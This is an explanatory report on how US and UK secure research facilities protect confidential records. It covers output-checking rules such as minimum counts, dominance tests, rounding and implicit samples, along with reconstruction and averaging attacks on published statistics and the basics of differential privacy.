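A 2026 policy change affected published statistics more than research access. In June the Commerce Department, the Census Bureau's parent, issued *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department of Commerce, 2026). This order bars the Bureau from adding random noise to protect its published statistics, but still lets it withhold figures or make them less detailed. The order could have caused problems for the centers, which often require noise in results about small areas. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders told a conference in August that the order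 does not apply to research from the centers if it carries the standard disclaimer that the views are the author's own. They were still reviewing joint projects with Bureau staff. For now, an outside researcher may be able to publish a noise-protected estimate that the Bureau could not issue as an official statistic.

### Accreditation in the UK

British researchers need accreditation under the Digital Economy Act, both for themselves and for their projects, and the research must serve the public good. They do not have to become temporary ONS staff or show that their work will improve ONS surveys. ONS runs the Secure Research Service, the best-known of the accredited facilities. It allows access only from approved settings, and the details depend on the dataset.

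Accreditation can also carry over from one facility to another. The UK Data Service runs a separate trusted research environment, SecureLab, for records too detailed to license as downloads. Both organisations teach the Safe Researcher Training course, which covers users' legal duties and how to spot a result that might identify someone. A researcher who has taken it does not have to start again at each secure lab, but still needs approval for each project.

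ONS, a single British facility, had 868 current projects in July 2026 and had started 254 in the previous 12 months. The US has about five times the UK's population, but its portal for all 16 agencies received 317 applications in 2025. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since one covers projects that began and the other covers requests, and 2025 was a bad year in the US. Even so, the ONS figure is large for the UK's size.

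ONS has abandoned its plan to move researchers to a newer platform, the Integrated Data Service. ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025) reports that ONS will keep the older Secure Research Service running indefinitely and that the newer platform has stopped taking applications for external research. ADR UK, a partnership that promotes research on government records, has helped fund the Secure Research Service since 2018. The newer platform's website closed in October 2025. In July, ONS was still working out what would happen to researchers' existing projects there, so a change of platform can disrupt work much as a loss of staff can.

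The UK's Digital Economy Act also allows a prison sentence of up to two years for someone who knowingly or recklessly discloses personal information supplied under its research powers. As in the US, the more likely penalty is loss of access.

### OpenSAFELY: analysis without browsing

A user of a research data center can open a file and read one firm's record after another. The rules forbid casual browsing, but the computer can't detect whether a user is curious or making a legitimate check on the data. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patients' health records, gives users no opportunity to browse records this way. *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*, by the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group behind the platform, describes how OpenSAFELY worked in 2023, when it covered the family doctors' records of more than 58 million people.

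A researcher writes her code on her own computer and tests it on dummy data that OpenSAFELY generates, which has the right format but describes no real people. When the code works, OpenSAFELY runs it on the real records, which stay on the servers of the companies that supply doctors' record systems. The researcher then logs in to a separate area that contains only the aggregated results. Two people independently check the results before any are released.

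OpenSAFELY has four levels of access. Only developers at the record companies can see the raw records. A small number of OpenSAFELY engineers can see a version with names and other identifiers removed or replaced. A few staff can see the extracts that each study's code produces, to check the quality of the data. Researchers can see only the fourth level, the results. The design reduces the number of people who can look at a patient's record, but some still can.

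OpenSAFELY keeps a public log of the code that researchers have run on patients' records and publishes the code itself within a year, so outsiders can check whether a study did what its authors promised. The US and UK secure labs review proposals and outputs, but they do not routinely publish every analysis run between those two stages.

The design restricts researchers to variables defined in advance and requires them to be competent programmers. Dummy data will not contain every strange value found in real medical records, so a researcher may misread an odd result that she could have explained by looking at a few real rows. The platform suits studies with a clear question and a well-understood dataset. It would suit the Census Bureau's researchers less well, because the Bureau wants them to examine individual records for errors and report what they find.

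Projects need approval from NHS England, which controls the data, and research projects need approval from an ethics committee as well. In 2023 they also needed a COVID-19 purpose, because the platform's legal authority came from a notice issued for the pandemic.

| | US research data centers | ONS Secure Research Service and SecureLab | OpenSAFELY (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The Census Bureau for its own data, with the tax authority or other agencies where their data are involved | UK Statistics Authority, under the Digital Economy Act | NHS England, plus an ethics committee for research |
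| What a project must offer | A benefit to Census Bureau programs, if it uses the Bureau's data | Research for the public good | Research or service evaluation with a COVID-19 purpose |
| Where users work | One of 37 centers, or an approved home workspace for some projects | An approved setting, which varies by dataset | Their own computer for writing code, and a remote desktop for viewing results |
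| What users can see | Individual records | Individual records without direct identifiers | Aggregated results only |
| Sanctions | Suspension or a lifetime ban; up to $250,000 and five years in prison | Loss of access; up to two years in prison | Users are bound by a signed data access agreement |

### Statistical purposes only

All these facilities protect people partly by limiting what anyone may do with the data. The most explicit rule is the US one, Title 13, which allows the Census Bureau's data to be used only for statistical purposes. The Bureau defines these as producing aggregate descriptions of groups of people or businesses. Nobody may use the data to make a decision about a particular person or business.

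The Bureau accepts that findings may still lead to policy changes that help or harm the businesses described. If the economist discovers that small foundries near the closed factory have stopped paying into their workers' pensions, she can publish the average, and legislators can respond with a stricter law that costs every foundry money. But if she notices one foundry whose figures look like fraud, she is not allowed to tell an inspector which one.

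The Census Bureau interprets the limit broadly when it reviews proposals. It rules out legal, regulatory and commercial uses of the microdata, and tells applicants to leave out any analysis that others could perceive as having such a purpose. Researchers at federal, state, local and tribal agencies are still eligible to apply, according to the bureau's *Restricted-Use Data*. A regulator's economist could therefore study an industry at a center, but could not use the center's records to build a case against a company.

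Title 13 also bars the use of census reports as evidence, but its wording covers only copies that respondents have kept. If a company keeps a copy of its census form, other government bodies cannot demand it, and nobody can use it in a lawsuit or an administrative proceeding without the company's consent. Many summaries describe the bar more broadly. The Congressional Research Service, for example, says it covers the reports that the Bureau collects from individuals and businesses. The Bureau's own copy has separate protections, namely the ban on any non-statistical use and the rule that only sworn staff may examine individual reports. An investigator should therefore be unable to get the form from either the company or the Bureau.

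These protections rule out requests like the one the Justice Department made in 1920 for its deportation cases. They also help the Bureau collect honest answers, because a business has less reason to lie on a form that can't be used against it. The Bureau worries about even the appearance of disclosure, because it believes people who expect a leak will stop responding even if none occurs.

A statistical enclave is designed so that nobody can use a record to act against a data subject, however serious the facts in it. A regulator who examined a dangerous AI model would want to use the findings to act against a specific company, so it would need a different rule about the purposes for which data may be used.

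## How does a checker decide whether a result may leave?

At a US research data center, at least two officials must approve a result before the researcher can take it away. They look at the records behind each number to judge whether anyone could use it to learn something about a single person or firm. Most of their tests need only counting and simple arithmetic, and the researcher must do the counting.

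The network of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC) explains the tests in two handbooks. *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) covers the rules, and *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) covers the steps. The Census Bureau was still referring researchers to both in February 2026. Some details may change because, according to Hart, the bureau's review board updated its own policy document in July, after the order against random noise.

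### From the researcher to the review board

Suppose the economist studying the factory closure wants to take out a table of average turnover by industry. She puts the table in one folder and the evidence that it is safe to release in another. The evidence includes a memo describing each sample of firms, the programs that produced the table, proof that she has rounded the numbers, and what the Bureau calls disclosure statistics. These are mainly counts of the firms behind each figure and measures of how far the largest firms dominate it. She must calculate them from the firms used in the analysis, because statistical software often automatically drops a firm that is missing an answer, and an analysis that began with 400 firms may end with 350.

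The center's administrator first checks that the request is complete and looks for risks in the table, and may ask for changes. If the administrator approves, the request goes to a Disclosure Avoidance Officer at the Bureau's headquarters. The officer can release the table, ask for revisions, or refer it to the Disclosure Review Board. Once the table has final approval, the Bureau emails it to the economist. If she edits a file during the review and the administrator didn't ask her to, the Bureau treats it as a new request.

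The Board writes the rules that the officers apply and decides the cases that they can't. It is an internal committee of 12 people, according to NC OSBM (2026), North Carolina's state budget office. It meets on Mondays, and officers must submit cases by noon on the Wednesday before. The researcher helps write a summary of the output, the problem with it and why she needs it. She must explain any specialist terms, because the members know statistics but may not know her field. The requests that officers most often refer to the Board have small samples, unusual formats, too many estimates, or results about small areas.

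The economist's study would probably go to the Board because of the area it covers. The Bureau applies special rules to any part of a state, or any group of such parts, that has fewer people than the least populous state. Only about 4 percent of counties are big enough on their own to avoid these rules. If she compares firms in the few counties around the factory with firms elsewhere, the officer cannot approve the result alone, and the Board will probably require random noise. A new method of adding noise may also need an outside expert's review and the chief scientist's approval. Under the 2002 procedure, a Bureau employee at the center could have cleared her county-level table without these steps.

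Other agencies may also review the results. The Social Security Administration has 24 to 72 hours to object to results that use its records. If a project combines data from several agencies, each one reviews the output.

### How long to allow

In 2024 FSRDC told researchers to allow at least eight weeks for numerical results, counted from the day the officer receives the request. It advised at least one week for program code, or for results that give only the direction and statistical significance of an effect. In its February 2026 handbook, the Census Bureau shortened the advised time for typical output to six weeks. Code still takes at least a week, but the large bundles that some journals require take several weeks.

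These figures are planning advice rather than measured averages, and a referral to the Board can lengthen the wait. Staff will not hurry a decision for an upcoming conference. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, expect the order against noise to send more researchers to the centers, because published data will contain less detail. Because the Bureau has also lost staff, the waits could well lengthen again.

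### Minimum numbers

The threshold rule sets a minimum number of people or firms behind any released figure. That minimum must be at least three, because if a turnover total covers only two firms, each can subtract its own turnover to get the other's.

No figure from a US center has a minimum below three. The FSRDC methods handbook lists the tax authority's higher minimums for smaller areas, which apply to tax records and to Census data mixed with tax records.

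| Area the figure describes | Minimum number of firms or housing units |
|---|---|
| The nation, or several states pooled together | 3 |
| One state | 10 |
| Part of a state | 20 |
| One ZIP code | 100 |

The higher minimums make sense for small areas because a figure could describe fewer people, and residents often know a lot about each other.

British facilities usually require a minimum of ten, whatever the area. Griffiths and colleagues report that data owners choose minimums from three to 30, depending on the data and how much risk they accept. A minimum of three stops Company A's subtraction. The higher minimum is a precaution because a reader may also combine the figure with another table or with outside information.

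The checker also has to count the right unit. A table may describe 40 supermarkets in a county that all belong to one company, so US checkers count firms even when the analysis is about individual shops or factories. The same problem occurs with workers, and FSRDC gives the example of 1,000 workers of whom 950 have the same employer. The average wage of all 1,000 would mostly reflect that employer's pay, so the researcher must also show how the workers are spread across firms.

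The US rules treat a count of zero as harmless, on the grounds that an empty cell contains no person or firm to learn about. This seems too lenient, because empty cells can reveal a neighbour's salary by ruling out every pay band but one, as the CBS example showed.

### Dominance

A total can include enough firms and still reveal one firm's approximate turnover. Suppose five firms have turnovers of 600, 300, 20, 15 and 5. The total is 940, and five firms are more than the national minimum of three. But the second-largest firm can subtract its own 300 and conclude that the largest firm's turnover is at most 640, which is within 7 percent of the true figure.

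The dominance rule blocks totals like this. For data from 1992 onwards, the Census Bureau uses a version called the p% rule. Let X be the total, x₁ the largest firm's contribution and x₂ the second-largest firm's. The total passes if

X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p / 100) × x₁

The left side is the combined figure for all firms except the two largest. Only this remainder prevents the second-largest firm from working out the largest firm's figure exactly, so the rule requires it to be at least p percent of that figure.

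The real value of p is secret, but 10 will do for illustration. The remainder in the example is 20 + 15 + 5 = 40. Ten percent of 600 is 60. Since 40 is less than 60, the checker blocks the total. If the three small firms had a combined turnover of 60, the second-largest firm's estimate would be 660, or 10 percent too high, and the total would just pass. (One sentence in the methods handbook has the inequality backwards and would block the safe totals. The formula is correct.)

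For data from before 1992, the Bureau uses the (n,k) rule, which limits the share of the total that the n largest firms may contribute. The total passes if

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ (k / 100) × X

The Bureau sets n at 2 and keeps k secret. If k were 90, for example, the example above would fail again, because the two largest firms contribute 900 of the 940, or about 96 percent.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose the largest firms have turnovers of 500 and 400, and the rest have 60 between them. The total passes the p% rule with p at 10, because 60 is more than 10 percent of the largest firm's turnover. It fails the (n,k) rule with n at 2 and k at 90, because the top two firms contribute about 94 percent of the total. The p% rule measures the disclosure risk more directly, since it is based on how well a competitor could estimate the largest firm's figure. If a business figure such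 as value added is negative, the checker ignores the minus sign in both formulas.

Researchers who need p and k for their work can learn them but may not pass them on. One likely reason is that a competitor could use p to improve its estimate. In the case that just passes, the second-largest firm knows that its rival's turnover is at most 660. If it also knew that p was 10, it could divide 660 by 1.1 and lower that limit to 600, the true figure.

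The Bureau will not release a total that it has withheld from its own published tables, even if the total passes these tests. The researcher is responsible for checking whether it has been withheld.

### Rounding

The economist will want to report how many firms she studied. This is an unweighted count, the number of firms or people in the analysis before any scaling up to represent the whole population. The FSRDC rounding scale is coarser for larger counts.

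| True count | What the researcher may report |
|---|---|
| Under 15 | "N < 15" |
| 15 to 99 | Nearest 10 |
| 100 to 999 | Nearest 50 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | Nearest 100 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Nearest 500 |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Nearest 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 or more | Four significant digits |

Rounding hides small differences between samples. If one analysis covers 4,312 firms and another covers all but six of them, both counts appear as 4,300.

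Almost every other number must have no more than four significant digits, so an average turnover of $2,345,678 becomes $2,346,000. This rounding gives only light protection, because the true figure is within $500 of the published one. It would do little to hide a firm that dominated the average, so the dominance rule has to come first.

Percentages need more care because they can reveal the counts behind them. Suppose 7 of 23 firms closed, and the researcher rounds 23 to 20 but reports the share that closed as 0.3043. A reader who tries every number of firms from 15 to 24 will find that only 7 out of 23 gives that share, and so recovers both counts. The rules therefore allow only one significant digit for a group this small, so she must report 0.3. They allow two digits for groups of up to 1,000 and three for groups of up to 10,000.

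### Medians, extremes and graphs

Some statistics are one person's answer. If a researcher lines up 101 people by income, the median is the income of the fifty-first. The centers replace it with the average income of at least 11 people, the one in the middle and at least five on either side. They release a maximum or minimum only if at least 11 people or firms share it. For example, they could release a top salary of exactly $150,000 if 20 people earned it.

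Graphs can reveal the same values less obviously. Griffiths and colleagues point out that statistical software often ends a graph's horizontal axis at the highest value in the data, so a reader can read the top income off the axis. A box plot summarises a spread of values with a box and two tails, and the tails usually end at the lowest and highest values. A scatter plot is worse because it has a dot for every person. In one of their examples, an isolated dot shows that a 35-year-old earns about £42,000. US centers generally refuse scatter plots of individual people or firms.

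US researchers who want to show how turnover varies among firms usually produce a density plot, a smooth curve that is high where many firms have similar values and low where few do. A firm far larger than the rest can still appear as a small separate bump at the end of the curve, and a competitor could read its turnover off the axis. The centers therefore require at least three firms in every section of the curve. The researcher must also cut 5 percent from each end to remove the extreme values.

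She must also hide the bandwidth, the setting that controls how much the software smooths the curve. The software often extends the curve one bandwidth past the largest value, so if the curve ends at 9.4 and the legend gives a bandwidth of 0.4, a reader can infer that the largest value is about 9. She may say she used the software's default setting, as long as she gives no number.

The file itself can also leak information. Programs such as Excel and Stata can store the original data inside a graph, so the centers accept only plain image files. The economist can avoid most of these problems by asking to release the numbers behind a graph instead. If the numbers pass the check, she can draw as many graphs from them as she likes outside the research environment.

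UK checkers may be more flexible. Griffiths and colleagues would let a researcher keep the whole curve, including its ends, if she removes every value from the horizontal axis. They warn that a reader could still work out the scale if the researcher has published the median and a measure of spread elsewhere.

### Regressions

A regression estimates how one quantity varies with others. The economist might use one to estimate how much turnover falls for firms near the closed factory, after allowing for their size and age. The main results are coefficients, which estimate the difference each factor makes. Every firm in the sample can influence a coefficient, so a coefficient usually reveals much less about any one firm than a table does. The Census Bureau asks researchers to release mainly regressions and to keep tables small.

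A simple regression can still reveal the same averages as a table. Suppose the economist's only factor is whether a firm is near the factory. In the results, firms elsewhere have an average turnover of 500, and being near the factory lowers it by 80. Anyone can work out that the nearby firms average 420. If there are only two of them, their total is 840, so a firm with a turnover of 400 can subtract its own figure and learn that the other's is 440.

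To prevent this, US checkers look at the size of both groups for every yes-or-no factor whose coefficient the researcher wants to publish. She must give the number of firms near the factory and the number elsewhere. If the outcome is also yes or no, such as whether a firm closed, she must give the number of firms in each of the four combinations. She need not give counts for factors that she includes in the calculation but leaves out of the published table.

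For business data, the checker must also know whether one or two firms supply most of the observations. The researcher can usually show this by counting the observations per firm and applying the p% and (n,k) formulas to those counts. She can use this easier test only if she leaves at least one of the regression's coefficients unpublished or includes a continuous variable, such as a firm's age in years. Either condition makes it harder to turn the regression back into a table of averages.

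British guidance is less strict. *Quantitative Data*, an online guide to output checking, divides statistics into "unsafe" ones that need checking, such as tables of counts, and "safe" ones that can leave without further checks, including regression coefficients. That is reasonable for a model with many factors and thousands of firms, but the two-firm example shows that not every regression is safe.

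### Program code

Journals increasingly ask researchers to publish their code so that others can repeat the work. Code normally contains instructions rather than results, so checkers review it more quickly than they review a table. Their main job is to make sure the code contains no data.

For example, the economist may have written an instruction that selects everyone with an income above 100,000. This cutoff is usually acceptable, because anybody might choose a round number without seeing the data. A cutoff of 104,326 is not, because it looks as though it came from the records and could be one person's income. FSRDC applies similar reasoning to places. A state's code is usually fine, but a county's code may reveal that a survey included that county, and the law often protects that information.

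Code comments written for colleagues can also describe the data, even without giving a number, as when a note says that only a few observations were dropped at some step. Researchers must also remove their usernames, which the Bureau calls James Bond IDs, and any details of its computer systems. A good test is whether the researcher could have written the code without ever entering the center.

### Releasing only the direction of an effect

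A researcher who needs an answer quickly can ask to release only the "sign and significance" of her results. The sign is whether an effect is positive or negative, and the significance is how unlikely it would be to find an effect that large by chance if there were really none. The economist's table would have a minus sign and perhaps two asterisks in place of a coefficient of −80.

This usually takes about a week, and the researcher normally has to supply only the number of people or firms in each sample. The reader can't do Company A's subtraction because there are no amounts to subtract from. Researchers often present such results at conferences to get comments before they settle on a final sample. If they later change the sample, no one can compare the new numbers with an earlier set, because they haven't published one.

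A statement gets the quick review only if its wording stays within narrow limits. "The effect is negative and statistically significant" qualifies, but "the effect is large" does not, because it indicates the effect's size, and "the results are similar" does not, because it relates one unpublished number to another. The rules for small areas still apply, so the economist might have to go to the Board even to report that the effect is negative.

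Of all the outputs that leave a research center, this is probably the closest to what an AI regulator might receive, which is a conclusion without the detail behind it. But a legislator who learns that the factory's closure reduced turnover, without learning whether it fell by 1 percent or 40, has little basis for deciding what to do.

### When a result fails

A researcher whose result fails a test can sometimes still release a revised version. The centers prefer her to combine groups, as the economist did when she merged an industry of two firms with a similar one. The table loses some detail but still includes every firm.

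She can also replace the unsafe number with the letter D, which tells readers that she withheld it to prevent disclosure. She usually has to remove other numbers too. Suppose a payroll table shows 45,000 for private employers, 55,000 for public ones and 100,000 for both. If the private figure is unsafe and she removes only that, a reader can recover it by subtracting 55,000 from 100,000, so she must remove the total as well. In a large table, each removal may require removing several other numbers, so officers accept this solution only for simple tables and send complicated ones to the Board. Sometimes it is better to replace the table with a sentence describing the pattern.

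### Rules or judgement

Checkers can agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree about whether a result may leave, because some apply fixed rules and others apply principles, a distinction Green and Ritchie described. In rules-based checking the minimum is fixed, while in principles-based checking it is only a rule of thumb.

Griffiths and colleagues give an example in which the two approaches lead to different decisions. A table lists the number of cancer cases in the whole UK by type, and a few rare types have only two or three cases. A rules-based checker applying a minimum count of ten must refuse the table or ask the researcher to merge the rare types. A principles-based checker can release it, because the table gives no age, town or hospital, and identifying the two or three people would be almost impossible. If the researcher broke the same table down by local authority, both checkers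 should refuse it, because an area such as the City of London has so few residents that a patient's neighbours might recognise them.

A table can also meet the minimum count and still be unsafe to release. Suppose it shows that all 12 employees of a small firm have received treatment for depression. Twelve is above the minimum, so a checker who looked only at the minimum would release the table. Anyone who knows an employee could then learn that this person had been treated for depression.

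All the major secure facilities for social science and public health in the UK, except those in Northern Ireland, use principles-based checking, according to *Quantitative Data*. Researchers there can ask for an exception if the result reveals nothing about anyone, is important, and they rarely make such requests. They have to justify the exception, and the checker makes the final decision. This approach takes time and training, and two checkers may reach different answers. Fixed rules are more consistent and need less skill, so they suit a statistical office that publishes the same tables every year.

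The US centers mostly follow fixed rules, and researchers must document that they have met every requirement even when the risk is low. Officers can still use their judgement to let harmless references to data stay in a program, and the Board can excuse a researcher from the rounding rules if she shows that her analysis needs more digits. The main difference from the UK is that a trained checker can make exceptions there, whereas in the US a committee decides the harder ones. The American arrangement should make exceptions more consistent, but a researcher with an unusual but harmless result may wait weeks longer for it.

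Checkers cannot settle every dispute. Griffiths and colleagues describe a 2011 case in which the UK Department of Health refused a freedom of information request for figures on abortions after 24 weeks, because the counts were so small that it thought someone might identify the women. The High Court ruled that the department should publish the figures because, as statistics, they were anonymous and no longer personal data.

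Griffiths and colleagues also allow that a result might be worth releasing even if it could identify someone. In their example, one patient in a clinical trial has a severe reaction to a new drug. Publishing the case might identify the patient, but it could also lead the maker to withdraw the drug before it harms others. The exceptions in *Quantitative Data* are narrower, covering only results that reveal nothing about anyone. Griffiths and colleagues add that the decision may belong to the organisation that controls the data, because the checker can estimate the risk to the patient but may have no authority to weigh it against the benefit to others.

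## Can results that are safe one by one expose a secret together?

Two results can each pass a checker's tests and still reveal a secret when both are released. Suppose an organisation's 50 staff earn £30,000 on average, and the 49 who are not the director earn £28,000 on average. Total pay is 50 × £30,000 = £1,500,000, and total pay without the director is 49 × £28,000 = £1,372,000, so the director earns £128,000.

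Statisticians call this differencing. Both averages pass the tests for single results, since each covers far more than ten people and the director receives less than a tenth of the total pay. Rounding both averages to four significant digits would barely help, because a reader could still work out the director's pay to within about £500.

### The group left over

To guard against differencing, US research data centers test what FSRDC calls implicit samples. An implicit sample is the group of people or firms left after subtracting one sample from a larger sample that contains it. Although no published figure describes this group, the researcher must identify every implicit sample and show that it would pass the usual tests on its own. In the pay example, the implicit sample is one director, so it fails.

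Suppose the economist has already released the average turnover of 400 firms across several states, and now wants the same average for the 398 that have a single site. The two firms left out form an implicit sample, which is below the minimum of three. The center would refuse the second average, which it would have approved if she had never asked for the first. FSRDC therefore advises researchers not to publish results on a sample that may still change, because dropping a few firms can block all later results.

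Changing a definition can have the same effect. A researcher might compare the wages of people with "some college or higher" to everyone else's, then repeat the analysis for people with a college degree. The difference between the two results describes people who started college but did not finish, so she must count that group too.

The rule has exceptions. She doesn't have to test the leftover group if she wants different kinds of estimate for the two samples, or only the sign and significance. FSRDC also says there is no implicit sample when each sample includes people who aren't in the other, which it calls "two-way traffic". This second exception is usually reasonable, but it would fail if each sample had just one person who wasn't in the other. Subtracting one pay total from the other would then give the difference between those two people's pay, and either of them could use it to work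 out what the other earns. An officer who notices such a case can still ask for more evidence.

The problem is harder when the two results come from different people. Researchers are supposed to consider earlier releases, other projects and official publications. FSRDC concedes that they may be unable to know about all previous output from a dataset, but it expects them at least to keep track of their own samples. Two unconnected economists could each release an average that passes output checking, and perhaps nobody would check what subtracting one from the other reveals.

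FSRDC has a more specific rule for tables that resemble official ones. A researcher who releases a more exact version of a protected figure that the Census Bureau has published may undo the protection. She must use the official figure, calculate her own from the same altered data where these are available, or persuade the Disclosure Review Board that the two figures are different enough.

### Turning tables back into records

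An attacker can use many published figures to rebuild the hidden records, which is known as database reconstruction. Each figure gives an equation that the records must satisfy, and with enough equations only one set of records fits.

Suppose three people live on a street. One table shows two residents aged 30 to 34 and one aged 70 to 74. A second table, covering only women, shows one in each age group. A third shows that both younger residents are White and the older one is Asian. Subtracting the second table from the first leaves one man, aged 30 to 34. The residents must therefore be a White man and a White woman aged 30 to 34 and an Asian woman aged 70 to 74, although no table combined sex, age and race.

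In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that making each answer slightly wrong does not stop someone from combining the answers to expose a secret. They considered a file with one yes-or-no fact about each person, and an attacker who can ask how many people in any group have a "yes". If every answer is wrong by much less than the square root of the number of people in the file, an attacker who asks enough questions can recover almost all of the file. For a file of 10,000 people the square root is 100, so errors of two or three would not protect the people in it.

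### Rebuilding the 2010 census

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a national scale. Many of them worked for the Census Bureau, so they could compare their results with the real records.

The Census Bureau protected the 2010 census partly by swapping the locations of some households' records. It considered the full swapped file too revealing to publish, so it released individual records only as a 10 percent sample that identified no area smaller than 100,000 people. Yet it published tables from the whole file for every census block, the smallest area it uses, and a block can have a single resident.

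The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. They wrote each figure as an equation about residents' sex, age, race and ethnicity, then used optimisation software to find a set of records that satisfied every equation. They could solve some blocks without software. For example, one block in South Dakota had a single resident, and three tables together showed that he was a White, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29.

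Different sets of records can fit the same tables, so a reconstruction that fits may still be wrong. Muralidhar (2022) raised this objection to the Bureau's earlier results in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions were possible and that each would attach different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating, for each block, the largest share of records that could differ between any two solutions. That share was zero in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, so the rebuilt records there must match the swapped file, with age given in 38 groups. Nationally, no more than 20.1 percent of the rebuilt records could differ from that file.

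So Muralidhar's objection fails for about a third of the population and has limited force for the rest. An attacker can do this calculation from public tables alone and know which blocks are certain. With 32 sets of tables instead of 34, the researchers could be certain about only 83 million people, so two more sets exposed another 14 million.

### Did the attack beat guessing?

The rebuilt records had no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to two lists of named people. One came from commercial data that anyone could have bought around 2010. The other used the census's own records of who lived where, to imitate an attacker with excellent information. For each match, they compared the race and ethnicity in the rebuilt record with the person's actual census answers. They then repeated the test with two kinds of guesses instead of the rebuilt records.

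| Method | Correct with commercial data | Correct with census-quality data |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 68.5 million (41.2% of matches) | 208.5 million (77.9%) |
| Guess the most common group in the block | 76.3 million (45.9%) | 205.1 million (76.6%) |
| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 66.3 million (39.9%) | 177.7 million (66.3%) |

An attacker with commercial data would have done better by guessing that everyone belonged to the block's largest group than by using the rebuilt records. Using the rebuilt records with excellent data would have beaten that guess by barely one percentage point.

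Critics had made this point about the Bureau's earlier figures. The demographer Steven Ruggles argued that the exercise was pointless unless the Bureau could show that reconstruction was better than chance at finding a person. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) compared reconstruction with the majority guess, which it called a "non-attack" because the census is supposed to tell people the main racial group in an area.

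Abowd and colleagues accept that the totals look alike but argue that totals are the wrong test. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing "White" every time is right for nine people but wrong for the tenth, who has the most to lose. They therefore looked at people who differed from their block's majority and were the only resident of their sex and age group. The blocks they could rebuild with certainty contained 3.4 million such people, and the rebuilt records gave their race and ethnicity with 95 percent accuracy.

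This is a good answer. The researchers chose a group for which the majority guess must fail, so its failure proves little, but that choice did not guarantee that the rebuilt records would be 95 percent accurate. Their results also show that the totals are a poor measure of harm. If the Bureau had published everyone's real census record, which would clearly be harmful, an attacker with the commercial list would have been right 49.4 percent of the time, only slightly more often than by guessing.

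The critics are still right that the first headlines exaggerated the danger. The 3.4 million are about 1 percent of the population, and the attacker learns only their race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues say that other census tables could reveal more sensitive facts, such as an adopted child or a household with more people than its lease allows, but they did not try to reconstruct these.

### Removing the noise from a query system

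Some statistical offices let users build their own tables online and use software to protect each answer automatically. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) census tool, TableBuilder, adds a small random amount to each count. If this amount changed every time, a user could ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers to cancel out the random amounts. TableBuilder prevents this by always adding the same amount to counts of the same group of people. It also hides very small counts and limits the questions users can ask.

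*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) describes two attacks that get past all these protections on systems of this kind. The first finds the range of the random noise, which the operator may have kept secret. The second removes the noise and recovers the true count. Both use only the answers the system gives an ordinary user.

This method is weak because a user can ask for one total in many different pieces. She can add the counts of men and women in a town, then the counts of people under 40 and people 40 or over, then the counts of people born in Australia and people born elsewhere. The true total is the same each time, but the noise differs because the groups differ. Suppose the system adds a whole number from −2 to +2 to each count, with each value equally likely. A single sum of two counts is typically wrong by about two. The average of 100 such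 sums is typically wrong by about 0.2, and rounding it to the nearest whole number gives the true total about 99 times in 100.

Keeping TableBuilder's noise method secret also makes legitimate analysis harder, and it does not stop an attacker who can average the noise away. *Statistical modelling under differential privacy constraints* (2023) tries to account for the noise when analysing small areas, but notes that the public documents do not give enough detail to reproduce it exactly.

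A trusted research environment has some protection here that an automatic system lacks. The custodian knows each user by name, and a checker would probably become suspicious of someone who asked for the same total in a hundred different ways.

### Limits on volume

The US centers also limit how much a researcher can take out before someone reviews the results together. A Disclosure Avoidance Officer can approve up to 5,000 estimates from the same sample or closely related ones. The Board must review any request that goes over this limit or has fewer than 30 people or firms in the sample for each estimate. For samples of under 150,000, the second limit is stricter.

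FSRDC has detailed rules for what counts as an estimate:

- A coefficient and its standard error, which measures its uncertainty, count as one.
- A second standard error for the same coefficient counts as half.
- The size of a sample counts once, however many tables repeat it.
- Every plotted point on a graph counts as one.
- Sign and significance results usually count as nothing.

Suppose the economist has survey data on 3,000 workers. Dividing by 30, she can release 100 estimates before the Board must review her work. A density plot of their wages with 40 points uses 40 estimates. A regression table with 20 coefficients uses 20 more, a second set of standard errors uses 10, and the sample size uses one, for a total of 71. If she then finds a mistake in her code and releases the 20 coefficients again, the corrected versions also count, and she has nine left. Interviewing the same workers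 every year for five years would not increase her allowance of 100, because the rule normally counts people rather than interviews.

These limits are far stricter than the Bureau's practice with its own tables in 2010. The 34 sets of tables used in the reconstruction contained about 5 billion independent figures, meaning none could be calculated from the others, or roughly 16 for every person in the country. A research center sends a request to the Board if the request has more than one estimate for every 30 people. With so few figures, an attacker could not rebuild most of the records unless other releases supplied the rest.

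The count is still a crude measure of risk. A national average counts the same as a figure about a dozen people, and two estimates were enough in the pay example. The centers therefore also test implicit samples, and an officer can refer a small sample to the Board even when it is within both limits.

### Differential privacy

Minimum counts, implicit samples and volume limits each block a particular method of attack. Differential privacy starts by defining what an attacker should not be able to learn by any method. Abowd and colleagues explain the idea with Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7 percent of people described themselves as White in the 2020 census. Anyone who guesses that a particular resident is White will probably be right. The guess does not breach her confidentiality, because it would be just as good if she had never filled in the form. A breach occurs when the attacker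 learns something that depends on her own record.

Differential privacy turns this into a limit on probabilities. Let M be the procedure that produces a published result, including any random noise. Let D and D′ be two versions of a file that differ only in one person's record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

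The left side is the probability of getting a result in S from one version of the file, and the right side is e^ε times the probability of getting such a result from the other version. The custodian chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value makes the two probabilities more alike, which gives stronger protection.

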